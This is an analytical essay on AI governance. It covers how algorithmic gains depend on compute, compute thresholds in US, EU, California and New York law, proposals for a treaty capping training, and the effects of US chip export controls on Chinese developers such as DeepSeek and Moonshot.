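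The gain from mixture-of-experts designs may also depend on compute. Gundlach and colleagues assign these designs a constant factor of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain rises with compute. One study estimates a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP, and the other estimates a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. These can't both describe the same rising gain, because the smaller run has the larger factor. If either estimate is roughly right, though, scale-dependent gains did not end with the Chinchilla correction.

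The table puts the cost of finding each innovation, from Barnett's catalogue, beside estimates of its compute multiplier.

| Innovation | Compute in the original experiments | Multiplier at small scale | Multiplier at larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer in place of LSTM | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 7.9 | 352 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (extrapolated) |
| Chinchilla correction | 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.0 at 10^19 FLOP | 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (calculated) |
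| Mixture of experts | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP (DeepSeek's version) | Not tested | 2 (Gundlach) or 7 at 10^22 FLOP (cited by Forethought) |
| Rotary encoding | 9.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 1.87 with 50M parameters | 1.35 with 110M parameters |
| Flash Attention | 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 1.06 with 50M parameters | 1.0 with 110M parameters, but training took a third less time |

### Whether small experiments can reveal large gains

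Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI might advance, argues that developers who can't afford large runs could still find innovations that help only at that scale, because they can run small experiments and extrapolate. He adds that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer developers can now afford a frontier run.

Josephson accepts part of this but replies that the meaning of "small" has changed. Leading laboratories now run what they call small experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than independent researchers can use. These experiments are large enough to show which ideas will work at scale, so a laboratory rarely needs a full frontier run to test them. In his view, discovery still takes a lot of compute, though much less than training a leading model. A hundred H100s running for a week at 40% of full speed perform about 2.4 × 10^22 operations, or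 600 times the total for the Transformer paper.

Both men can cite evidence for their views. Gundlach and colleagues found the difference in slope between the LSTM and the Transformer using eight old chips and models with fewer than 100 million parameters, by training each design at many sizes and comparing the curves. Testing at a single size would have shown the Transformer's advantage but not that it grows with model size. This favours Davidson, although the researchers already knew which design had won.

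Kaplan's advice supports Josephson's position. His group also trained models at many sizes and extrapolated, and the result misled the field for about two years. At the scales the group tested, the wrong recipe performed as well as the right one. But part of the error was in the bookkeeping, and a more careful analysis of the small runs might have caught it. The case shows that extrapolation can fail with no sign of trouble in the small runs, but it doesn't show that only a run of 10^23 FLOP could have revealed the mistake.

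Forethought also argues that larger experiments make an invention easier to notice if its advantage grows with scale. If nobody had yet invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at today's scale that someone would notice. A government would therefore find it hard to hold back algorithmic research while letting training runs keep growing. A cap on the size of training runs would keep some inventions less useful and harder to recognise.

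How much such a cap would slow progress is uncertain. Using an earlier version of Gundlach's results, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain from better algorithms between 2017 and 2025, when compute grew, with a 155-fold gain for a training run held at 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer. Without another advance of that size, methods designed for a fixed budget might improve much more slowly than the usual threefold a year, and a compute threshold would stay effective for longer. But these figures leave out most gains from data, distillation and post-training.

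No published experiment gives the compute multiplier of reinforcement learning at different scales. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because much of the recent improvement in AI systems has come from the form of reinforcement learning that developers use for reasoning models. In that form, the model tries many answers to problems that a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Forethought suspects that the method depends strongly on scale, because a model that almost never succeeds gives it almost nothing to strengthen.

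### Two opposite readings for chip controls

Barnett expects that US export controls will not slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states probably already have enough hardware to make innovations like the ones on his list. Josephson expects the controls to slow progress by making the major scale-dependent innovations harder to discover and validate, though smaller improvements would continue.

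Part of the disagreement disappears when we separate the compute needed to find an innovation from the compute needed to benefit fully from it. Barnett counts inventions, and most of the earlier ones took little compute. Josephson looks at where the gains are largest, which is mostly in large training runs. They can both be right if an innovation takes little compute to find but a lot to exploit, as seems to have been the case with the Transformer. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute can find or copy such an invention as easily as anyone else. But if the gains grow with compute at the rates Gundlach and colleagues measured, the rival would get less than half of the leader's efficiency multiplier, so a tenfold shortage of chips would become roughly a 24-fold shortage of effective compute.

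Weighting Barnett's list by value strengthens his argument about discovery. The Transformer accounts for 72% of Gundlach's total in log terms, and its development would have fit well under a cap of 10^21 FLOP. The same cap would have ruled out the Chinchilla experiments, which account for 16%. These weights depend on the long extrapolation and on one exceptional invention, which is weak evidence for predicting the next one.

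Josephson and Barnett still disagree about discovery. Josephson says that controls will make it harder to discover scale-dependent innovations, but his evidence mostly concerns the scale at which such innovations help. He, Sanderson and colleagues even note in their paper that researchers may often first identify them in small experiments. Barnett has direct evidence on how much compute discovery took, and for the years up to 2023 it supports his view. The innovations of 2024 fit Josephson's view better, since most of them took around 10^23 FLOP. However, three of those eight were introduced with bigger models whose developers had compute to spare, so they may have used more than they needed.

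Even 10^23 FLOP is a small amount of compute for a country. A thousand H100s running at 40% of full speed can do it in about three days. An embargo that leaves a country with tens of thousands of chips therefore could not block experiments of that size, though a legal cap on each developer's experiments could. An embargo can still reduce the number of such experiments. Sanderson and colleagues point out that a laboratory with more compute can try more ideas, including ones that take little compute to test, and so may find more of the scale-independent innovations. How much that matters depends on how many attempts fail for each one that succeeds. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to learn how much compute the failed attempts used.

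## How compute thresholds have fared in law and in treaty proposals

No government has yet capped the size of an experiment or a training run. The compute thresholds in existing laws determine which developers must report on their models and test them, so a badly placed threshold leads to missing or needless reports and tests. Proposals for an international treaty go further and would forbid training above a set amount of compute.

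### The thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, contained the first compute threshold to take effect, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article. Companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the federal government. They also had to report how they protected the model's parameters from theft and what they learned from red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a model cause harm. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It told the Secretary of Commerce to update these conditions regularly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

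The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, has a lower threshold and heavier duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for reasons such as a large number of users.

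Article 51(3) of the act requires the European Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the Commission could change the figure or introduce further thresholds. The Commission had done neither by 27 July 2026, the date of the legal text on its *Article 51* page, although the EU had amended other parts of the act by then.

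In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a first bill with a compute threshold. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a milder version. SB 53 requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. Its compute threshold is 10^26 operations. In the bill's findings, the legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time" (California SB 53, 2025).

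New York's original RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5M, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The state has since amended the act to resemble California's. The amended act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so a distilled model trained with fewer seems to fall outside it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the amendment identifies large developers by revenue instead of compute and cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10M to $1M.

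| Law | Threshold | Compute that counts | Who bears the heaviest duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological models) | Training, with no further detail | Any company above the threshold | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data | Any provider above the threshold | In force, figure unchanged |
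| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Original run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes | Developers with revenue above $500M a year | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Original run and later training or fine-tuning | Developers with revenue above $500M a year | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### What the thresholds have caught

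Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler write in *Training Compute Thresholds* that by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above the executive order's 10^26 threshold, which was meant to cover only future models. They found one officially reported model above the EU's 10^25 threshold, Inflection-2, and a few others, including GPT-4, that outsiders had estimated to be above it.

The number then rose quickly, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted over 30 models at GPT-4's scale. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. The EU act targets abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Dozens of models can't all fit that description, so the threshold that identified the frontier in 2024 now covers a much larger group.

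The order's threshold for biological models had the same problem almost immediately. By mid-2024, one protein model had used six times the threshold amount of compute and many others were within a factor of ten of the threshold, without posing a clearly different risk from earlier models. Developers could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, and some general models with biological abilities were already below that share.

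A compute threshold reliably identifies the most capable models only if those models also took the most compute to train. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, defended thresholds by arguing that this had consistently been true of language models. But Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model that OpenAI had released earlier that year. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

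Both models are probably well above 10^25 FLOP, so the EU threshold would have covered both. A threshold set close to the compute of the largest models is more likely to miss a capable one. A regulator who had kept up with the frontier by raising the threshold to just below GPT-4.5's compute might have missed the better model that came out a few months later.

### Hooker's case against fixed thresholds, and the reply

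In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against fixed thresholds before most of this happened. She pointed out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number. To justify a figure, officials would have to know which dangerous abilities appear at which amount of compute. Researchers can predict a model's average error in predicting text fairly well, but not when it will acquire a particular ability, and they often fit their curves to fewer than 100 models. Setting a legal threshold also requires predictions about models trained with several orders of magnitude more compute, where such curves are least reliable.

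Hooker also argues that the relation between compute and ability is changing too fast for any fixed compute threshold to work. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. The 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23, a multilingual model, easily beats the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because they concern model size, while the laws set their thresholds in training compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by the amount of training text (C ≈ 6ND), so an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22 times as much text takes about as much compute as a 176-billion-parameter one. The estimates of catch-up progress described earlier support her point better because they measure compute.

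Her other complaint is that the laws don't clearly specify what to count. For example, it is unclear whether the developer of a mixture-of-experts model should count the operations for all the experts or only for those active when the model runs, and whether a company that combines several models into one product should add their compute together. Many developers also start from a model that someone else trained and released, and may not know how much compute went into it. The laws also treat two models with the same count alike, even if only one has had safety training.

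Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. More compute usually lowers a model's prediction error, lower error usually brings more ability, and more ability usually brings more risk, but each link is loose. They defend thresholds as a first filter, which selects a few models for closer and more expensive tests and leaves the rest alone. They argue that the results of those tests should then determine what a company must do to make its model safe. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before carrying out a full risk assessment.

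Compute has clear advantages as a filter, which has to work early and with little effort. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. Capability tests can be run only during or after training, and a developer could prepare a model to do badly on them. Heim and Koessler think Hooker pays too little attention to the modest role that thresholds play in the laws.

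Their reply deals well with harmless models above the threshold, since the EU lets a provider argue that a model is safe, but less well with dangerous models below it, which get no further test. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, give the example of the Ukrainian military, which uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest chips. Heim and Koessler would leave such specialised systems to other rules. A more serious failure would be to miss a general-purpose model with a dangerous ability because little of its compute counted toward the threshold. The Commission could designate it as a systemic risk, but only after somebody had noticed what it could do.

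The two sides also disagree about how abruptly the link between compute and risk might weaken. Both cite an estimate that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Hooker sees this as a reason to distrust any count of training compute. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety margin of about tenfold and expect the link to weaken gradually. They also advised regulators to count only pre-training, because later training usually took about 1% as much compute. They wrote this just before developers began training reasoning models with much more reinforcement learning. The EU and the two states count later training, which now seems the safer choice.

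### Compute that the thresholds don't count

Even a broad definition of training compute leaves out the compute that a finished model uses to answer a question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below a threshold could therefore match one above it by working longer on each problem. Giving 100,000 times as much compute per question to a model like GPT-4 would probably waste most of it, though, because researchers first have to find ways for the model to use the extra time. But later results from ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, show performance still rising after a 10,000-fold increase.

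Legislators can't easily fix this by adding run-time compute to the total. Run-time compute depends on how each customer uses the model, so the same model could be below the threshold for a short question and above it for a long one. A threshold on total use would mainly identify the models with the most customers, because answering all their questions may take several orders of magnitude more compute than training did, without making any single answer better.

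With distillation, the legal definitions leave out a different part of the compute. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters generates a trillion tokens of text, and a developer uses them to train a model with 20 billion parameters. Generating the text takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token, and training the small model takes 1.2 × 10^23. California's definition covers the training but doesn't mention generating data. The EU counts both, which brings the total to about a fifth of its threshold. The EU's list of examples doesn't mention the compute used to train the large model, which might have been 10^26 FLOP.

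The Commission's guidelines close part of this gap. *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that a smaller variant of a general-purpose model still counts as a general-purpose model, however little compute it took to make. The basic duties for such models therefore apply to it, but the heavier duties for systemic risk do not apply automatically.

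### Why a filter should rise and a cap must fall

As shown earlier, a compute threshold meant to guard against a known danger has to fall as algorithms improve. A threshold meant to single out the most advanced models has to rise with the compute that developers use, because unknown dangers are most likely to appear in models more capable than any before. If it stayed fixed, it would soon cover many models that regulators already understand.

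The EU's threshold shows how quickly the figures needed for the two purposes diverge. Suppose that 10^25 FLOP was right for both in June 2024. The table gives the figure each purpose would have required two years later, and the cost of a training run of that size at Heim and Koessler's price of $7M for 10^25 operations.

| Purpose of the threshold | Yearly change | Figure in June 2026 | Cost of a run that size |
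|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the most advanced models | Up fivefold | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP | $175M |
| None, leave it fixed | None | 10^25 FLOP | $7M |
| Follow a fixed ability, slow progress | Down threefold | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | $0.8M |
| Follow a fixed ability, fast progress | Down tenfold | 10^23 FLOP | $70,000 |

The unchanged threshold now serves neither purpose well. It covers models trained with a twenty-fifth of the compute used at the frontier, and it misses new models that can do, with less compute, what took 10^25 FLOP in 2024. But lowering it to 10^23 FLOP would impose duties on anyone who can spend $70,000 on a training run, including many universities and start-ups.

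Heim and Koessler see the same dilemma, but add that a threshold for a fixed ability need not fall as fast as algorithms improve, because society may learn to defend itself against that ability, and regulators can then allow models that have it. They also criticise the EU for listing hardware efficiency as a reason to change its threshold, since more efficient chips don't change what a model trained with 10^25 operations can do.

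A threshold could rise automatically. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far, which would allow for a case like GPT-5. Hooker would scrutinise the top 5 to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index that combines compute with tests of ability. This would give regulators a steady number of models to examine. But a developer would not know before training whether its model would rank in the top group, and the regulator would need data on every developer's models to rank them. A relative rule also stops covering an ability once it is common, even if it is still dangerous.

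Tests of a model's abilities come closest to measuring what regulators want to know. Gupta and Reddie want export controls and disclosure rules to rest on tests of weapons-relevant abilities, with evaluators keeping the tests up to date. Such tests would catch a small, efficient model, but only if someone ran them on it after it had been trained. A law could instead use effective compute, which adjusts for improvements in algorithms. Heim and Koessler advise against this because there is no agreed way to measure it and regulators would need companies' private technical details.

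Basing duties on a company's revenue avoids some of these problems, because revenue doesn't shrink when the company's algorithms improve. But California and New York apply the revenue test in addition to the compute threshold, so a company with $1B in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties as a frontier developer under either law. A revenue test alone would miss a small company with a very capable model. For run-time compute, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* tentatively suggests keeping the 10^26 FLOP threshold and adding a lower one for some systems.

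None of the governments discussed here has yet changed a compute threshold because algorithms improved. The changes so far were made for political or economic reasons. Besides revoking the executive order, the Trump administration announced in 2025 that it would rescind a framework that used 10^26 operations to decide which models' parameters needed an export licence. The Commerce Department cited the burden on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. Gupta and Reddie conclude that a threshold is easy to bargain away if the government has never defined the harm it should prevent. Officials also can't tell whether such a threshold should rise or fall.

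### A treaty that caps training

In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed an international agreement to cap training. As Peter Barnett describes it in his analysis in *The Closing Window*, states would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute and move all AI chips in clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory to ensure they went only to monitored data centres, and monitoring devices would check that nobody used the chips for prohibited training. People could keep using existing models. States would let each other verify compliance, since none would hold back for long if it suspected its rivals of cheating.

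The plan focuses on training because later steps are much harder to control. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it. Its parameters fit in about a terabyte of storage, and no state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

Better algorithms would gradually make even unmonitored clusters dangerous. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP today, and a treaty leaves clusters of 16 H100s unmonitored. Such a cluster, running at 40% of full speed, performs about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, a five-hundredth of what the model needs. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, a year of training on the cluster will be enough after 2.7 years. Under his range of 2- to 50-fold, reaching that point would take between 1.6 and 9 years. Ten such clusters training one model together over the internet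 would reach it a year sooner at the tenfold rate.

States could lower the limit on unmonitored clusters, but then inspectors would have to find many more clusters. Barnett therefore thinks a treaty meant to last more than a few months would probably have to restrict research too. He rates each threat to the plan by how easily governments could undo it. They could recover from a failure of chip monitoring and could, with difficulty, find and collect scattered chips. But he calls continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since published methods stay known.

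The cap on training would not stop such research, because many of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took very little compute. The treaty would have to restrict the research directly. Barnett would limit the rules to work that makes AI more capable in general or allows training across scattered clusters. Governments could track the relevant researchers and interview them regularly. He believes few people can advance the frontier, so a state that recruited them for a secret programme would risk discovery.

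### Objections to restricting research

The most practical objection is that nobody could verify such rules, and Barnett concedes much of it. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. A state might also keep inspectors out of its classified programmes even if none of them broke the treaty, so its rivals could not tell whether it was complying. He cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. But those inspectors could count missiles and launchers, and a small experiment leaves almost no comparable evidence.

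AI systems that can do AI research would make the problem worse, because rules that depend on tracking and interviewing people would miss much of the work. A state could also make progress without hiring any well-known researchers. Barnett gives this as one reason to stop before anyone builds such systems.

Dangerous research is also hard to separate from useful research. Better data selection or a better way of normalising a network's values makes a medical model cheaper to build as well as a dangerous one. A narrow rule would leave many of these gains unrestricted, so the cap would continue to lose its effect, while a broad rule would stop work that benefits many people, especially those with little compute. Gupta and Reddie already criticise compute controls for keeping poorer countries technologically dependent. Limits on efficient methods would add to that dependence, because developers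 with few chips rely most on those methods.

The case for accepting these drawbacks depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether governments will recognise the danger in time. Barnett argues that no one can identify the point of no return in advance, so governments should act early. For now, he recommends tracking chips and AI capabilities, keeping chip production concentrated, developing monitoring devices and starting diplomatic talks. He presents these as modest steps that would keep a treaty possible. But none of them limits research, so algorithmic progress, which he considers almost impossible to reverse, would continue while governments prepared.

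## Chinese AI under US chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, though no government has capped AI training. For most of that period, the controls kept out much less compute than would be expected from the rules. Chinese developers have stayed only about half a year behind American ones, and opponents of the controls conclude that better algorithms can replace chips. That follows only if the controls left Chinese developers short of compute.

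### What the controls withheld

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export licences, wrote the first controls in October 2022. They covered a chip only if both its computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips exceeded set limits. Nvidia complied by slowing the links. Its H800 computed as fast as the banned H100, and Chinese firms could buy it legally until BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on 17 November 2023. The 2023 rule also required licences for chips sent to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

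Chinese developers could still rent computing time on chips in foreign data centres. The 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China, but it didn't expressly mention selling such an entity time on chips that stayed abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already barred this, but the renting continued on a large scale for three years.

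Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers also brought chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

A more recent estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report. The Hindustan Times reports that, by the institute's estimate, nearly a quarter of this supply is remote access and another fifth is smuggled chips. More than two-fifths of China's compute therefore came through routes that the controls had left open or failed to close.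 Such totals are rough, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* earlier estimated 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

Rented and smuggled chips matter even more for the best models. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's total compute in November 2026 but a third of the compute that can train frontier models, because rented chips are newer and sit in larger clusters. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. China has never been able to buy Blackwell chips legally, so those developers must have rented or smuggled them.

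Chinese developers were short of money as well as chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Without export controls they would still have bought fewer chips than their American competitors, so the controls can't explain the whole difference in compute.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* opened the way for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip less advanced than Blackwell. But China's government has in effect blocked H200 imports to push its companies towards domestic chips.

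### DeepSeek-V3 and the case against the controls

The best-known evidence against the controls is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training took 2.788 million H800-hours, which would cost about $5.6M at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took about 30.84 million H100-hours, eleven times as many. V3 did better than the Llama model on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report.

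After DeepSeek followed V3 with a reasoning model in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Critics of the controls argued that withholding the best chips achieves little if DeepSeek could match Meta with second-best chips and a tenth of the chip time. They also argued that a shortage may push developers to find efficient methods they would otherwise have missed. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, gave the second argument some support when he told Congress that limited access to compute and capital was among the reasons Chinese developers concentrate on efficiency.

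The published figures show that nearly all of the saving came from using fewer parameters per token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but each token passes through only 37 billion of them, while Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion for every token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama on about 15.6 trillion, so the rule C ≈ 6ND gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama. That ratio of 11.5 is almost the same as the ratio of chip-hours, so each chip did about as much useful work per hour at DeepSeek as at Meta. That was good engineering by DeepSeek, whose chips had slower links.

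This is a real compute multiplier, but the comparison with Llama overstates it. If compute requirements fall by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, five months of ordinary progress accounts for a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. Much of the rest reflects Meta's choice not to use a mixture-of-experts design, even though such models already existed.

The $5.6M also covers only the final training run. It excludes earlier research and experiments, according to DeepSeek's report, and the cost of the separate reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3. Dario Amodei, in the essay quoted earlier, mentions reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which he puts within a factor of two or three of what the major American developers had. V3's final run used 2,048 H800s for less than two months. If the reports are right, DeepSeek had plenty of other chips to use in finding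 the methods that made the run cheap.

### Why compute might still decide the lead

Amodei accepts that V3 was impressive engineering but says it fit the existing trend. In his account, it came close to American models seven to ten months older at a considerably lower cost, but the saving was far smaller than people had suggested and about what steady efficiency gains would produce. His main argument relies on developers' habit, described earlier, of spending such savings on larger models. DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers could apply them to their larger stocks of chips and keep their advantage.

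Amodei's argument depends on more compute continuing to produce better models. He predicted that systems smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that export controls would largely determine whether China could build them too. By the Institute for Progress's count, China now has the equivalent of millions of H100s. These chips are spread over many companies, which also use them to serve customers, so no single developer has close to that many. Still, the controls have not kept China below the level Amodei wanted. He has a commercial interest in the controls, since his company competes with DeepSeek. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who argues that China should stay dependent on American chips, has at least as large a commercial interest in opposing them.

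Other defenders of the controls focus on how the US government designed them. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* treats V3 as a reason for smarter controls, since DeepSeek trained it on the H800, a chip that the first version of the rules allowed. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies makes a similar case in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025). The controls failed to withhold compute in two cases he describes. DeepSeek's engineers made up for much of the effect of the H800's slower links by assigning part of each chip to managing communication with other chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also made large numbers of chips for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, through companies that hid the real customer.

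This reply answers the claim that V3 refuted the controls. It gives much less support to the claim that tighter controls would have worked, because that claim is about an embargo that never took place. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His testimony is useful because he had no reason to praise the controls, but it doesn't show how far ahead DeepSeek would have been with more chips.

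More signs of a compute shortage have appeared since then. Engineers at DeepSeek, Alibaba and the start-up Moonshot told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by the Hindustan Times, that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked compute. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers shortly after it released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and apologised in October for limiting the use of an update. In November DeepSeek restricted the length of documents users could give its chatbot, reportedly to free chips for training. Efficient methods have not removed the shortage, and these companies want as many chips as they can get, as Amodei's argument implies.

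### How far behind China is

Published estimates put the gap at around half a year. 80,000 Hours reports that China's best models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. The Institute for Progress gives the same number, so the two may share a source. In May 2026, Epoch AI put open models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, about four months behind. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

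These measurements compare slightly different things, because an open model may come from an American or European developer, and China's most capable model may not be open. Lags based on release dates also leave out models that a developer has finished but not released. If American companies hold their best models back longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is wider than the published one. Developers can also tune models to well-known tests, which would make the gap look narrower.

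It is harder to decide whether half a year is surprisingly short. Both 80,000 Hours and the Institute for Progress compare it with a 16-fold American advantage in compute. In the simple model described earlier, where both sides know the same methods and increase their compute fivefold a year, a 16-fold shortage gives a lag of 8.5 months if compute requirements fall tenfold a year, or 12 months if they fall threefold. To be only 6.5 months behind, Chinese developers would need something equivalent to two to four times as much compute, such as better methods, distillation or putting a larger share of their chips into training.

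But the advantage may not be 16-fold. Sixteen times China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents would be 74 million, while the earlier ChinaTalk article cites an Epoch AI estimate that leading chip designers had sold 20 million in total. Even with rapid growth since then, 16 is very unlikely to be the ratio of total stocks, and ServerNews describes it as an advantage in training compute. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and puts the ratio at six or seven for 2027. In the same model, a sixfold shortage gives a lag of 5.5 to 8 months. On that figure, shared methods and unequal compute would explain the whole measured gap, without superior Chinese algorithms or distillation.

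### The dispute over distillation

American developers say that Chinese companies keep up partly by distilling American models. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had detected and disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai). OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. The Institute for Progress also lists distillation as a main reason the gap between American and Chinese models is so small. China's government has rejected such accusations.

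Moonshot denies that distillation explains its progress. According to VOA, it told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. Anthropic and OpenAI can see suspicious traffic from their own customers, which is evidence that someone collected outputs but does not show how much those outputs improved a particular model. Moonshot knows what it trained on, but it has a strong incentive to deny copying.

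Outsiders could test the claim about architecture by training models of several sizes with K3's design and with a standard one, on the same data, and comparing how much compute each design needs to reach the same performance. If K3's design needed much less, that would support Moonshot's claim. It would not rule out distillation, because the architecture and distillation could have improved different stages of training. Chan told VOA that curbs on distillation mainly affect post-training, and therefore the smaller releases between flagship models. Limits on rented compute matter more for the large pre-training runs behind the flagships.

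The answer changes what the small gap implies for chip controls. If K3's gains came from architecture, Moonshot found a compute multiplier while short of chips, and others can find more. If the gains came from the outputs of American models, they depended partly on the compute used to build those models. Chinese developers would then stay a few months behind for as long as they had access to American models, however few chips they owned, but they would have no way to overtake American developers. In that case, tighter chip controls would do little to widen the gap, while tighter control of American developers' services might widen it considerably.

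### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and is the first US rule written specifically to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence then. BIS decides applications case by case.

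The rule defines a significant volume as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. ChinaTalk equates this with about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to a data centre's covered customers combined, and data centres that share workloads over a network count as one.

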